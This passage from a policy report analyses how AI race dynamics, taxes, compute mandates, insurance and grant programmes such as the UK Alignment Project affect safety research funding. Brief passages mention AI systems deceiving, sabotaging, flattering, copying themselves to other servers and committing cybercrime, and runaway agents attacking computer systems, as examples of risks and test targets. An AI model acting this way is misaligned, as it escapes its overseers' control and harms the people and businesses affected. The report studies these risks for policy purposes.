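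The race has a 75% chance of ending in disaster, though the leader would choose total safety if it had no rival. The model includes only the competing teams, all of which get nothing if there is a disaster. Competition can therefore push safety far too low even without counting the harm to outsiders.

Less enmity would increase safety. If e fell from 0.8 to 0.4, safety would double to 0.5. Extra competitors usually reduce safety, partly because the top two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. More surprisingly, information can also reduce safety. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to an invented case in which e is 0.5 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 0.4.

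| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 60% | 84% |
| Only their own capability | 82% | 89% |
| Every team's capability | 73% | 87% |

The race is safest when teams do not know where they stand, because they cannot tell when cutting their precautions would win it. Adding teams can reduce the danger in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

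### What public research does to the race

Armstrong and colleagues did not include publicly funded research in their model. The calculations below add it and do not come from their paper. They keep Δ at 0.2 and e at 0.8, so safety is 0.25 without the research.

Suppose the research halves the score that every team gives up for a given level of safety. A team's score is now c − s/2, and the rival has to be less safe than the leader by more than 2Δ to overtake it. The leader can therefore choose s = 2Δ/e, which is 0.5. It still gives up 0.25 of its score but gets twice as much safety. If the research cut the loss to a quarter of its original size, the leader could choose total safety.

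Now suppose the research instead gives every team at least a 10% chance of building a safe AI, even with no precautions, so that a team's chance is 0.1 + 0.9s. If the leader kept its own s at 0.25, its chance would be 0.325. But the change also makes it more attractive to skip precautions. A rival that dropped all precautions and won would get 0.1, while staying behind would be worth 0.2 × 0.325, or 0.065, so the rival will now overtake if it can. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its s from 0.25 to 0.20, the size of its lead, so that even a rival with no precautions cannot pass it. The chance of a safe outcome is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28.

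A smaller floor can do harm. With a floor of 0.04, the leader cuts its own precautions enough to lower the total to 0.24, slightly worse than with no research. In this example, the research helps only if the floor exceeds about 0.06.

| Effect of the research | Leader's own s | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No research | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Halves the cost of safety for both teams | 0.50 | 0.50 |
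| Halves the cost for the leader only | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Halves the cost for the rival only | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gives both teams a floor of 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Gives both teams a floor of 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The leader does better if it keeps a cheap safety method to itself, because a rival with the same method can compete more easily. Secrecy makes everyone safer here only because the leader is certain to win. When other developers also have a chance of winning, as in the value formula, secrecy has a downside, because one of them could win without the method.

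The floor is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risks because something has made an activity safer. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022), Trager, Bova and colleagues ask whether AI safety breakthroughs always lead to safer systems. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains that risk compensation usually removes only part of the benefit of a safety device such as a seat belt. In a race it can remove all of the benefit, because companies use the extra safety to build riskier systems that outcompete their rivals'. In the app's model, small safety advances may not reduce the risk until more performance becomes prohibitively expensive for companies. Further advances then reduce it. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, since they are already pushing performance as far as they can.

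For a public funder, the type of research matters as well as the amount. A quicker way to audit a model would lower the cost of safety, which rewards developers who take precautions. Better defences for the computer systems that a runaway model might attack would protect careless developers too. Such defences could still be worth funding, but a funder should expect developers to offset some of the benefit by taking fewer precautions.

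### The safety tax and the price of computing power

The race above has a fixed safety tax, meaning the cost, delay or lost performance a developer accepts to make its system safe. Each unit of safety costs one unit of speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the tax depend on how powerful the system is. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

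performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 3 means odds of three to one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly each kind of work improves with more computing power. θ measures the safety tax, or how much harder systems become to make safe as they become more powerful. If θ is negative, more powerful systems are easier to make safe.

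Cheaper computing power lets developers buy more of both kinds of work, but for identical developers it improves safety only if θ is less than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer quadruples its computing power for each purpose. Its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 40% if θ is 0.5, but fall by about 30% if θ is 1.5. Besides making each system safer directly, research that lowers θ could therefore determine whether cheaper computing makes AI safer or more dangerous.

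A very large subsidy to a single developer also makes the race safer, because its rivals can no longer compete and the developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy may make the race less safe, even if it goes to a developer that worries somewhat more about safety than its rivals, because the rivals may neglect safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues reached these conclusions by solving many numerical examples on a computer, and did not prove them in general. They also assumed that the prize for winning is fixed. If better performance itself earned more money, even an enormous subsidy might not make the winner safe.

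In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on risk depends on the number of companies. When there are few, the extra resources can reduce the risk, because each company can put more into safety. Above a critical number of companies, extra resources make the race more dangerous. Each additional company also raises the risk by shifting the industry's resources towards speed. But a public project that put safety before speed could encourage private developers to be more careful, and so could a single company's credible promise to go slower.

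### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let luck affect the outcome in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model of two competing states, a number m sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is ahead by 0.2 has about a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and about an 88% chance when m is 10. As m grows, the chance approaches 100%, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

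This changes the result about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. If a small lead largely decides who wins, the danger from close races outweighs the benefit, and public knowledge is worse than each state knowing only its own capability. If luck matters more, public knowledge is safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example of how ignorance can cause haste. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

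Developers can also respond to one another over time, which a model with a single choice of safety level leaves out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can speed up or pause at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate as alignment research and institutions improve. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, and the risk may grow with the distance. Both companies race if the risk is low relative to profits and hold back if it is high. In between, either pattern can last because neither company gains by changing course alone.

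Public research would make the threshold rise faster, which would make restraint easier to sustain but would not guarantee it. Where the risk is low enough, racing can continue even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can develop AI. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related problem in which each company would stop if its rival did, but when they cannot monitor each other well, each keeps going while it waits for the other to stop.

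These models therefore reach different conclusions about information partly because they describe different decisions. Learning that a rival is close can tempt a developer to cut corners, but an agreement to go slowly is hard to keep if developers can't see whether the others are keeping it. Research on measuring capabilities could encourage corner-cutting or help sustain an agreement, so its value depends partly on whether developers have any arrangement to slow down.

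### How much comes from the race itself

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of competing for a prize from the effect of imposing danger on others. Three developers race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main example, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they instead followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% risk.

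Gan attributes about 65% of this difference in risk to the contest for the prize, and the rest to each developer ignoring the danger it creates for the others. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for about 44%. These figures are averages, because each cause's share depends on which one Gan removes from the model first. They are also only illustrative, since the inputs come from an imagined scenario. Even the common rule leaves out harm to customers and the public, and a rule that included this harm might require still more caution.

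In this model, giving more computing power to safety reduces risk, but less than slowing down does. If every developer gave 25% of its computing power to safety, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The race would also slow if capability findings spread between developers. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would choose the same pace as under the common rule. This is an extreme case, because real developers publish late and leave much out.

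### What customers will pay for

Commercial competition can also reward safety. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the race between AI companies has given them strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main evidence is Petri, an AI agent that tests other models in realistic conversations designed to elicit deception, sabotage, excessive flattery and other misbehaviour. A separate model scores the results. During 2025, misalignment scores fell sharply even as models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress, though Rinehart says xAI was an exception.

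He adds that people learn how to make technology safe largely by building it, testing it and correcting mistakes. Stopping would deprive them of some of the knowledge they need to manage the danger. Automated audits help because they give engineers a number to improve, so they can work on safety as they would on any other product feature.

The trend is good evidence that leading developers work on at least some kinds of alignment without being forced to, but weaker evidence that competition is why they do it. The companies may also have acted out of concern about the technology, and xAI faced the same competitors. Rinehart himself warns that the trend may not last as models become much more capable.

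Trout agrees that competition should lead developers to do a good deal of safety work when that work improves their products. A developer that stopped its models from making things up would gain a large advantage, because unreliable models are hard to sell to banks and other cautious customers. Customers can read reviews and try products. Developers have much weaker incentives to prevent accidents that are rare or that mainly hurt third parties. The table gives Trout's examples.

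| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a chatbot's bad advice | A model reproduces somebody else's copyrighted work |
| Large and rare | A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down systems across many businesses | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

The Hugging Face break-in was a milder version of the last example. A customer choosing between chatbots could not have compared the risk of such an incident beforehand, and would have had little reason to pay more to avoid it.

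Experience does not reveal rare dangers quickly either. Suppose one system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The more dangerous system still has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99.9% for the safer one, so their records will almost certainly look the same.

Trout cites several signs that developers neglect such risks. Press reports describe companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities or finishing them only after release, and OpenAI disbanded its team working on how to control superhuman AI. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% wanted society to give safety research higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" priority when the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, and Trout infers that catastrophic risks are especially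 neglected. This is a lot to infer from a change in wording, and the survey measures opinion, not spending. The reports about testing are more direct evidence, though they cover only a few cases.

The two kinds of safety overlap. Customers dislike models that deceive them or sabotage their work, and the same behaviour could contribute to a catastrophe. If these faults have a common cause, commercial work on everyday reliability will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. But a model that behaves well in ordinary use and fails only in rare situations may sell well even if its developer never fixes the fault.

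Public money is therefore likely to add more by funding work on rare failures than by helping companies fix errors their customers already complain about. It could also fund better ways to measure rare dangers. If customers could compare developers on those dangers, competition might push developers to do some of the safety work they now neglect, though customers would still have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

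## How much to spend, and whether taxpayers or developers should pay

If developers spend too little on safety on their own, a government needs to estimate how much more is worth spending. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the method that US agencies apply to ordinary safety rules, which is to put a price on a life and then estimate how many lives the money would save. At the usual American price of about $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

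Jones took the idea from the response to covid. Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think advanced AI is at least as dangerous. Jones accepts that the comparison has limits and that 4% may not have been the right amount. But the covid response suggests that people will give up a lot to avoid a small chance of dying.

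### What Jones's model recommends

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. People should keep spending on safety until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of it. Jones writes this condition as:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of the spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries cautious round numbers: 0.01 for η, 1% for δ, and 180 for v ($10 million divided by consumption of $56,000 per person). Their product is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

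A fuller answer requires guessing how much spending would reduce the risk. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Share of GDP to spend each year |
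|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

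More effective spending can lower the total, as in the sixth row, because people achieve most of the possible risk reduction sooner. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

Only the last row of the table gives weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, even without considering the interests of people in the far future.

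However, Jones's percentages look too high even on his own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, but it would cut each person's chance of death by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing the whole 1% risk would be worth only $100,000. The cause seems to be mismatched units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The formula measures spending against ten years of income but values a life in multiples of one year's consumption.

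When the units match, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and the rough estimate falls from 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18%, or about $56 billion. Jones did not make this recalculation. The $56 billion is still many times what any government or charity now spends on AI safety. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones recommended spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

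The answer depends on how much the spending lowers the chance of extinction. At $10 million a life, $10 billion is worth spending if it saves 1,000 American lives on average. In a population of about 340 million, this means lowering the chance of extinction by about 3 in a million. Jones's baseline implies that the first $10 billion would lower it by only about 1 in a million, because it spreads the benefits fairly evenly over tens of trillions of dollars of spending. The first few billion in a neglected field probably achieve far more than that. If they removed just a thousandth of a 1% risk, that would be about three times the reduction needed. This is a good case for a bigger budget, but nobody can measure effects this small, so the model cannot determine how much bigger it should be.

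Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises other doubts in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* People knew what they were paying for with covid, but it is less clear what spending on AI risk would achieve. Americans spend about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, where the dangers are more predictable. Investment in AI is about 1% of US GDP, so Jones's average answer would mean spending eight times as much on safety as on AI. Lashkari also questions the surveys behind many risk estimates, because their wording and who responded may exaggerate the danger. This matters less for Jones, whose baseline risk of 1% is well below the 5% or 10% that the typical researcher gave in the largest survey.

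### A third of research budgets

A better-known target is a share of AI research budgets. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Their broad list of research problems includes interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, ways to reduce bias, and defences against AI-enabled attacks.

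There is little evidence for the one-third figure. Bengio and colleagues describe a third as comparable to what these organisations spend on capabilities, and point out that only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. The work they cite for the proposal is a list of unsolved safety problems, which does not show that a third would be enough or that less would be too little. A third is also not really comparable, because a company that spent the other two-thirds on capabilities would spend twice as much on them as on safety.

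The proposal slightly predates the final version of the paper, published in *Science* in May 2024. In October 2023, a statement from IDAIS (2023), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, called for leading developers to commit at least a third. It also called for governments to fund safety and governance research at universities and charities in at least the same proportion.

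A target of this kind is easy to understand, and it grows with the industry. If Americans invest about 1% of GDP in AI, a third of that would be around $100 billion a year, though research is only part of the investment. But safety may not need money in proportion to capabilities. Tripling a company's training budget doesn't make a hard theoretical problem three times harder, though testing many more models probably does cost more.

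Developers are free to ignore a target, and voluntary promises have a poor record. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years, but it disbanded the team responsible the following year. A government that wants developers to pay will probably have to compel them.

### A tax on chips or computing

Jones ends his paper by asking whether to tax graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. He does not suggest a rate. If companies spent $300 billion a year on AI chips, a 1% sales tax would raise $3 billion, about three times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

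Much of the money from a chip tax would come from companies that do not build frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A chip tax would therefore fall on AI broadly, making it a steady source of money but a poor way to charge those who create the most danger.

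To tax only the computing used for frontier training, a government would have to measure it. A developer might train a huge model, use its answers to train a small one (distillation), and declare only the computing for the small model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends closing this loophole by counting all the computing a developer uses on the way to the final system. Chips are easier to count, since few companies make them, but buyers could stock up before a chip tax began or put their data centres in another country. Developers would have more reason to avoid a large tax in these ways than a small one.

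The revenue from a chip tax could go to a science agency, a new institute or a panel of outside experts, and whoever receives it decides what to research. The tax therefore leaves open how to award grants. Earmarking the money does not guarantee extra research, because legislators can cut the ordinary science budget by the same amount.

The tax would also make computing more expensive, which in Jensen and colleagues' race model can make AI either safer or more dangerous. A 1% tax would have little effect either way, so the case for it depends on what the money funds.

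### A required share of computing

A government could instead make developers do the research themselves. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that each frontier developer might have to use at least 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. This leaves at most 5% for developing more capable models, so the rule is meant to slow AI as well as make it safer. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, and regulators would raise it once they saw that it worked.

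Developers give up some progress or sales, and they choose the research topics. The hard part is making sure they really do safety research. AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix safety with capability work, and developers know far more about their projects than any regulator. It therefore proposes that auditors simply check whether the developer has published the results and the code. A developer that used its safety allocation to improve its models would then pay for all the computing but share the benefit with its competitors.

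A developer that must publish everything may keep its best models and methods out of the experiments, which would make the findings less relevant to the systems that matter most. The proposal would let developers withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design. They could ask the auditors for more exemptions case by case, but the auditors would insist that they publish any advance in capabilities. Developers could also meet the requirement by donating computing power to outside safety charities.

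The customer minimum has loopholes too. A developer could sell computing to a friendly company, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The developer could also train on records of its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would ban both practices and give auditors roughly the access that trusted employees have. Whistleblower protections and penalties for violations would help, because many people would have to be involved in hiding the use of a large share of a company's chips.

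A developer could also comply with a rule reserving a quarter of its chips for safety research by running experiments that teach nobody anything. The rule wouldn't oblige the company to hire good researchers or give them time. Publication would at least let outsiders see that the work was poor, but it wouldn't make the developer choose the questions most likely to embarrass it.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a more conditional approach. Regulators would identify the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A developer would have reason to shift resources to safety research or to customers only after crossing a threshold. This avoids costs while the danger is low. But much safety research takes years, so a programme that starts only when a developer crosses a threshold may finish too late.

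### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would make developers pay through premiums. Insurers have a reason to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. Trout reports that insurers in other industries have funded safety research, audited their customers and spread better practices. But insurance also causes moral hazard, where people take less care because somebody else bears the loss. Compulsory insurance therefore makes AI safer only if insurers' efforts prevent more harm than this carelessness causes.

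Competing insurers have much the same problem as competing developers, because an insurer that pays for research also reduces its rivals' claims. Trout therefore wants a single specialised insurer, ideally a customer-owned mutual, to cover the few major developers. In the earlier example, none of the four developers would fund a $60 million safety method alone, but an insurer that covered all four would save $100 million in claims.

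The mandate would cover only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. A broad mandate could produce a market in cheap policies for everyday mishaps. Elsewhere, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and have helped them avoid liability by complying superficially or hiding information. Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy the law while in effect insuring itself.

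The insurer would choose research that reduces its expected claims. This works well for large accidents with survivors who can sue, such as an attack by a runaway agent on hospital computers, but badly for the worst cases. Like a developer with limited assets, an insurer whose policy pays at most $20 billion gains no more from preventing a $1 trillion accident than a $20 billion one. Research that reduces ordinary disasters may also reduce extreme ones, but a government could not rely on insurers to fund work on dangers that would leave no survivors to make a claim.

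### Whether customers or capability research should give up the computing

If developers must use a set share of their computing for safety research, that share has to come from capability research or from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two. It considers a developer that starts with AI that can automate coding and takes 18 months to reach AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Its stock of chips doubles every six months, so even a constant share is a growing amount of computing.

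Each month with a dangerous model adds some risk, and so does each step to a more capable one. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later risk in proportion. Half of the normal learning happens without dedicated computing, for example through studying models in use. The other half depends on dedicated computing, which has diminishing returns, so raising safety's share of computing from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

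A regulator tries to make the total risk as low as possible within two limits:

- The service budget limits how much customers can lose, compared with full speed. In the main case it is 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.
- The deadline says that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. It stands for a rival who would otherwise catch up.

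If the computing for safety research comes from customers, capability advances still arrive on time, but customers get less service in the meantime. The value of their service rises with the square root of their computing, so each further cut reduces that value by more than the last. With a constant share, the budget lets the regulator cut customers' share of computing from 45% to 35.2% and raise safety's share from 5% to 14.8%.

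Taking the computing from capability research instead slows progress, delaying the end by about three days for each percentage point taken. Safety knowledge then has more time to build up before each new level, but exposure to the existing models lasts longer. On balance, a unit of computing taken from capability research cuts the risk by about 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

But delay also hurts customers, because each month of it postpones an increase in the value of their service. Once the developer finishes its capability research, it no longer needs half its chips for that work. If customers can use all of the freed chips, their share rises from 35.2% to 95%, and the value of their service rises by √(0.95 ÷ 0.352) − 1, or 64%. If they can use none of them, perhaps because the data centres were built for training, their share returns to 45% and the value rises by only 13%.

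Gan calculates that customers and capability research are equally good sources of extra safety computing when the gain is 34%, which corresponds to a customer share of 63.5% after the work ends. Customers are the better source above this threshold, and capability research is better below it. When customers can use all the freed chips, taking computing from them reduces risk by about a third more than taking it from research, for the same loss of service. When they can use none, taking it from research has a similar advantage.

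In the main case, timing matters more than where the extra computing comes from. The table shows policies that take all the extra computing from customers and use the same 11.5% budget.

| Share of computing for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

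Knowledge gained early protects against all the risk still to come. Customers also lose less by giving up computing early, when there are fewer chips and the models are weaker. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well improves the best result by less than one percentage point. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best policy in the table lowers it to 14%, and the 63.5% threshold does not change.

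These percentages follow from assumptions and are not estimates of the risk from real AI. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example, along with a guess that good regulation could reduce it to 40%. Gan treated the 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause and chose the productivity of safety research to match, so the model assumes that such research works well. It also assumes that the danger ends when the developer reaches its goal. In one variation where the danger continues, the chance of catastrophe is over 99% even with the extra safety work. The model also represents competition from a rival only as a deadline.

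The threshold is sensitive to inputs that outsiders can partly check. If capability research uses more than 64% of the computing at full speed, cutting it slows progress less, and it becomes the better source whatever customers can use later. Anthropic's accounts suggest that paying customers received at most 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026, while at least 73% went to research, free users and the company's own needs. Gan concludes from those figures that extra safety computing should come from capability research, though the true research share could be below 64% once free users are excluded. Capability research is also the better source when the service budget exceeds about 30%, because customers then have so little left that taking more from them is always worse.

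### Public money and developers' money

If safety knowledge is worth most before the final stretch, as in Gan's model, public money that arrives late loses much of its value. A rule requiring developers to devote a share of their computing to safety research can start quickly, because they already have the chips and the staff. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could force developers to slow down today with little preparation. A new chip tax takes longer, because it needs a law, a collection system and a spending programme before any researcher gets paid. A government can avoid part of that delay by funding grants from general revenue first and introducing the tax later.

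Developers' own researchers also have better access. They can study the internals of the newest models, including versions that never go on sale, while a university team with a generous grant may have only the public product. Computing, whether bought with tax money or donated by a developer, doesn't give outside researchers this access unless the model's owner agrees to provide it.

Public funding is better for independence. A company that must devote a quarter of its computing to safety will find it easier to work on faults that annoy customers than to gather evidence that its next model is too dangerous to release. A publicly funded researcher has no product to protect, though politicians may favour particular companies and topics. Insurers are somewhere in between. An insurer wants to know about the dangers its policies cover, but a mutual insurer belongs to the developers it is supposed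 to discipline.

A tax is also easier to enforce than a rule about what chips are used for. Cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or serving customers, according to research that Gan cites. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, and companies keep few records that would help. Anthropic says it plans its computing as a whole, not job by job, and its estimate that safety takes about 6% of its research computing relies on rough labels from a single week. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, commits them to monitoring their models and hiring independent auditors but sets no minimum for safety computing.

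Mislabelled research could undo much of the benefit of requiring developers to spend a share of their computing on safety. Suppose a developer must use 25% of its computing for safety and may use 5% for capability research. If a fifth of its "safety" work makes models more capable, it has doubled its capability research while appearing to comply. The AI Futures Project allows for spillover of about this size in its forecasts. Gan's results suggest that the uncertainty most worth resolving is how much safety work advances capabilities. A regulator who fixes the shares without knowing how productive safety research is loses at most 0.15 percentage points of risk reduction in the main case. When safety work may also advance capabilities, the loss can reach 5.9 points.

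Public funders also have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, but they can judge one project at a time, and a wrong decision wastes one grant. They can pay people outside the companies to develop the audits that a required share would depend on. A government therefore has reason to begin with tax-funded research and a small pilot of required shares, set at around 5%. The AI Futures Project says that at this level, little harm would follow even if developers spent the whole share on capabilities.

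## Open grant calls and directed research programmes

Governments distribute most of their research funding as grants, which they award in two main ways. In an open call, researchers propose projects and reviewers choose among them. In a directed programme, a manager decides which problems to work on, finds teams to solve them, and can stop or redirect a project that is going badly. Britain's Alignment Project is an open call. AI Forge in the United States and Safeguarded AI in Britain are directed programmes.

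An open call suits a field in which no one knows which approach will work. Suppose a funder pays for 60 projects, and each has an independent 2% chance of a major result. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Now suppose all 60 rely on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. Each project has a 4% chance of success if the assumption holds and none if it fails. Each project's overall chance is still 2%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 46%, a risk that a manager takes by picking every project to fit one theory.

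A directed programme suits work whose parts are useful only together. If a safety method needs three separate advances, and an open call has a one-in-three chance of funding each, it will fund all three only about 4% of the time. The manager of a directed programme can pay for all three, and can also ask for work that few researchers would propose themselves, perhaps because it is tedious or hard to publish.

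### How the Alignment Project chose its grants

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the public backers included Canada's AI safety institute, UK Research and Innovation (the main British funder of university science) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences also joined. Researchers could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, and the funders would consider more for an exceptional project. Amazon also offered up to £5 million of cloud computing, and private investors could back ideas with commercial potential.

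Open grant calls also set research priorities. *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's official notice to applicants, listed two priority questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Researchers chose their own approach to these questions, and the government encouraged people who had never worked on alignment to apply.

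Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. AISI researchers read these and picked a shortlist. Each shortlisted team then worked with one of those researchers, called a research sponsor, for about three or four weeks to improve its plan and budget. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions.

*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) lists five criteria that every proposal had to meet: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. Sponsors could not sit on the final panel, because they might favour the teams they had helped.

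*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in 13. The funded teams work in eight countries.

Around 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants failed at the first stage, before the independent panel saw their applications. AISI's own researchers therefore shaped the result much more than the panel did. The published timetable gave them only a week between the deadline and the shortlist, though they could start sooner on applications that arrived early. An unusual idea could easily fail in such a quick review, and AISI gave no individual feedback to applicants it did not shortlist.

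The short first stage saved researchers a lot of work. If an expression of interest takes a week to write and a full proposal takes four more, the applicants spent about 1,200 working weeks in total, compared with 4,000 if everyone had written a full proposal. That is still 20 weeks of work for each funded project. A directed programme can reduce this work by approaching a few suitable teams, but its manager has to know who they are.

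### Speed and hiring

AISI planned to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November 2025, less than four months after the launch. The government announced the grants in February 2026, almost seven months after the launch. This is fast for a new international fund with about a dozen backers, although some preparation must have happened beforehand.

The original plan called for projects to begin soon after the decision, which was difficult for universities because they often need months to recruit a researcher. Applicants at an August 2025 webinar asked how they could hire anyone in time. A project with a fixed end date loses the months spent hiring. This gave an advantage to teams with staff already in place, which works against the aim of attracting people from other fields.

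The eligibility rules favoured established institutions too. A lead applicant needed an employment contract with a university, charity or other eligible organisation for the length of the grant. Most PhD students could therefore join a project but not lead it. Some funders would support companies, subject to extra checks. But a limit on state subsidies could rule out businesses that had received more than £315,000 of certain grants in the previous three financial years.

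Smaller grants can be awarded faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs a Challenge Fund for work on AI security, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, and the timetable in its *Grants* implies a decision within about ten weeks of an application. The first grant scheme AISI delivered, the Systemic Safety programme, selected 20 projects on risks from the spread of AI through the economy. The Alignment Project invited applicants rejected from either scheme to try again.

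A funder can stop paying for a failing project under an open call. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. If a team cannot finish, the funders review the case and may end the grant or ask for part of the money back. These powers protect the budget, but they are weaker than a programme manager's power to change what a team works on, because the team wrote the plan and the funder mainly decides whether to keep paying for it.

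### From £15 million to £27 million

In February 2026 the project's backers added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the new money. The rest came from Microsoft and other new partners, including Australia's AI safety institute and several philanthropic funds.

Official accounts differ on whether the £27 million was the amount available or the amount awarded. In February, AISI and the UK government described it as money available for research. AISI's project website, *The Alignment Project*, later reported that the first round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. The later account is more reliable because it describes a finished round, and OpenAI had already explained that its contribution would fund more projects in that round. Its figures also imply an average grant of about £450,000, which is well within the advertised range.

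The fund pays out its awards as the work proceeds, and it recommended that projects last between six and 24 months. Some of the £27 million may therefore not reach researchers until 2028.

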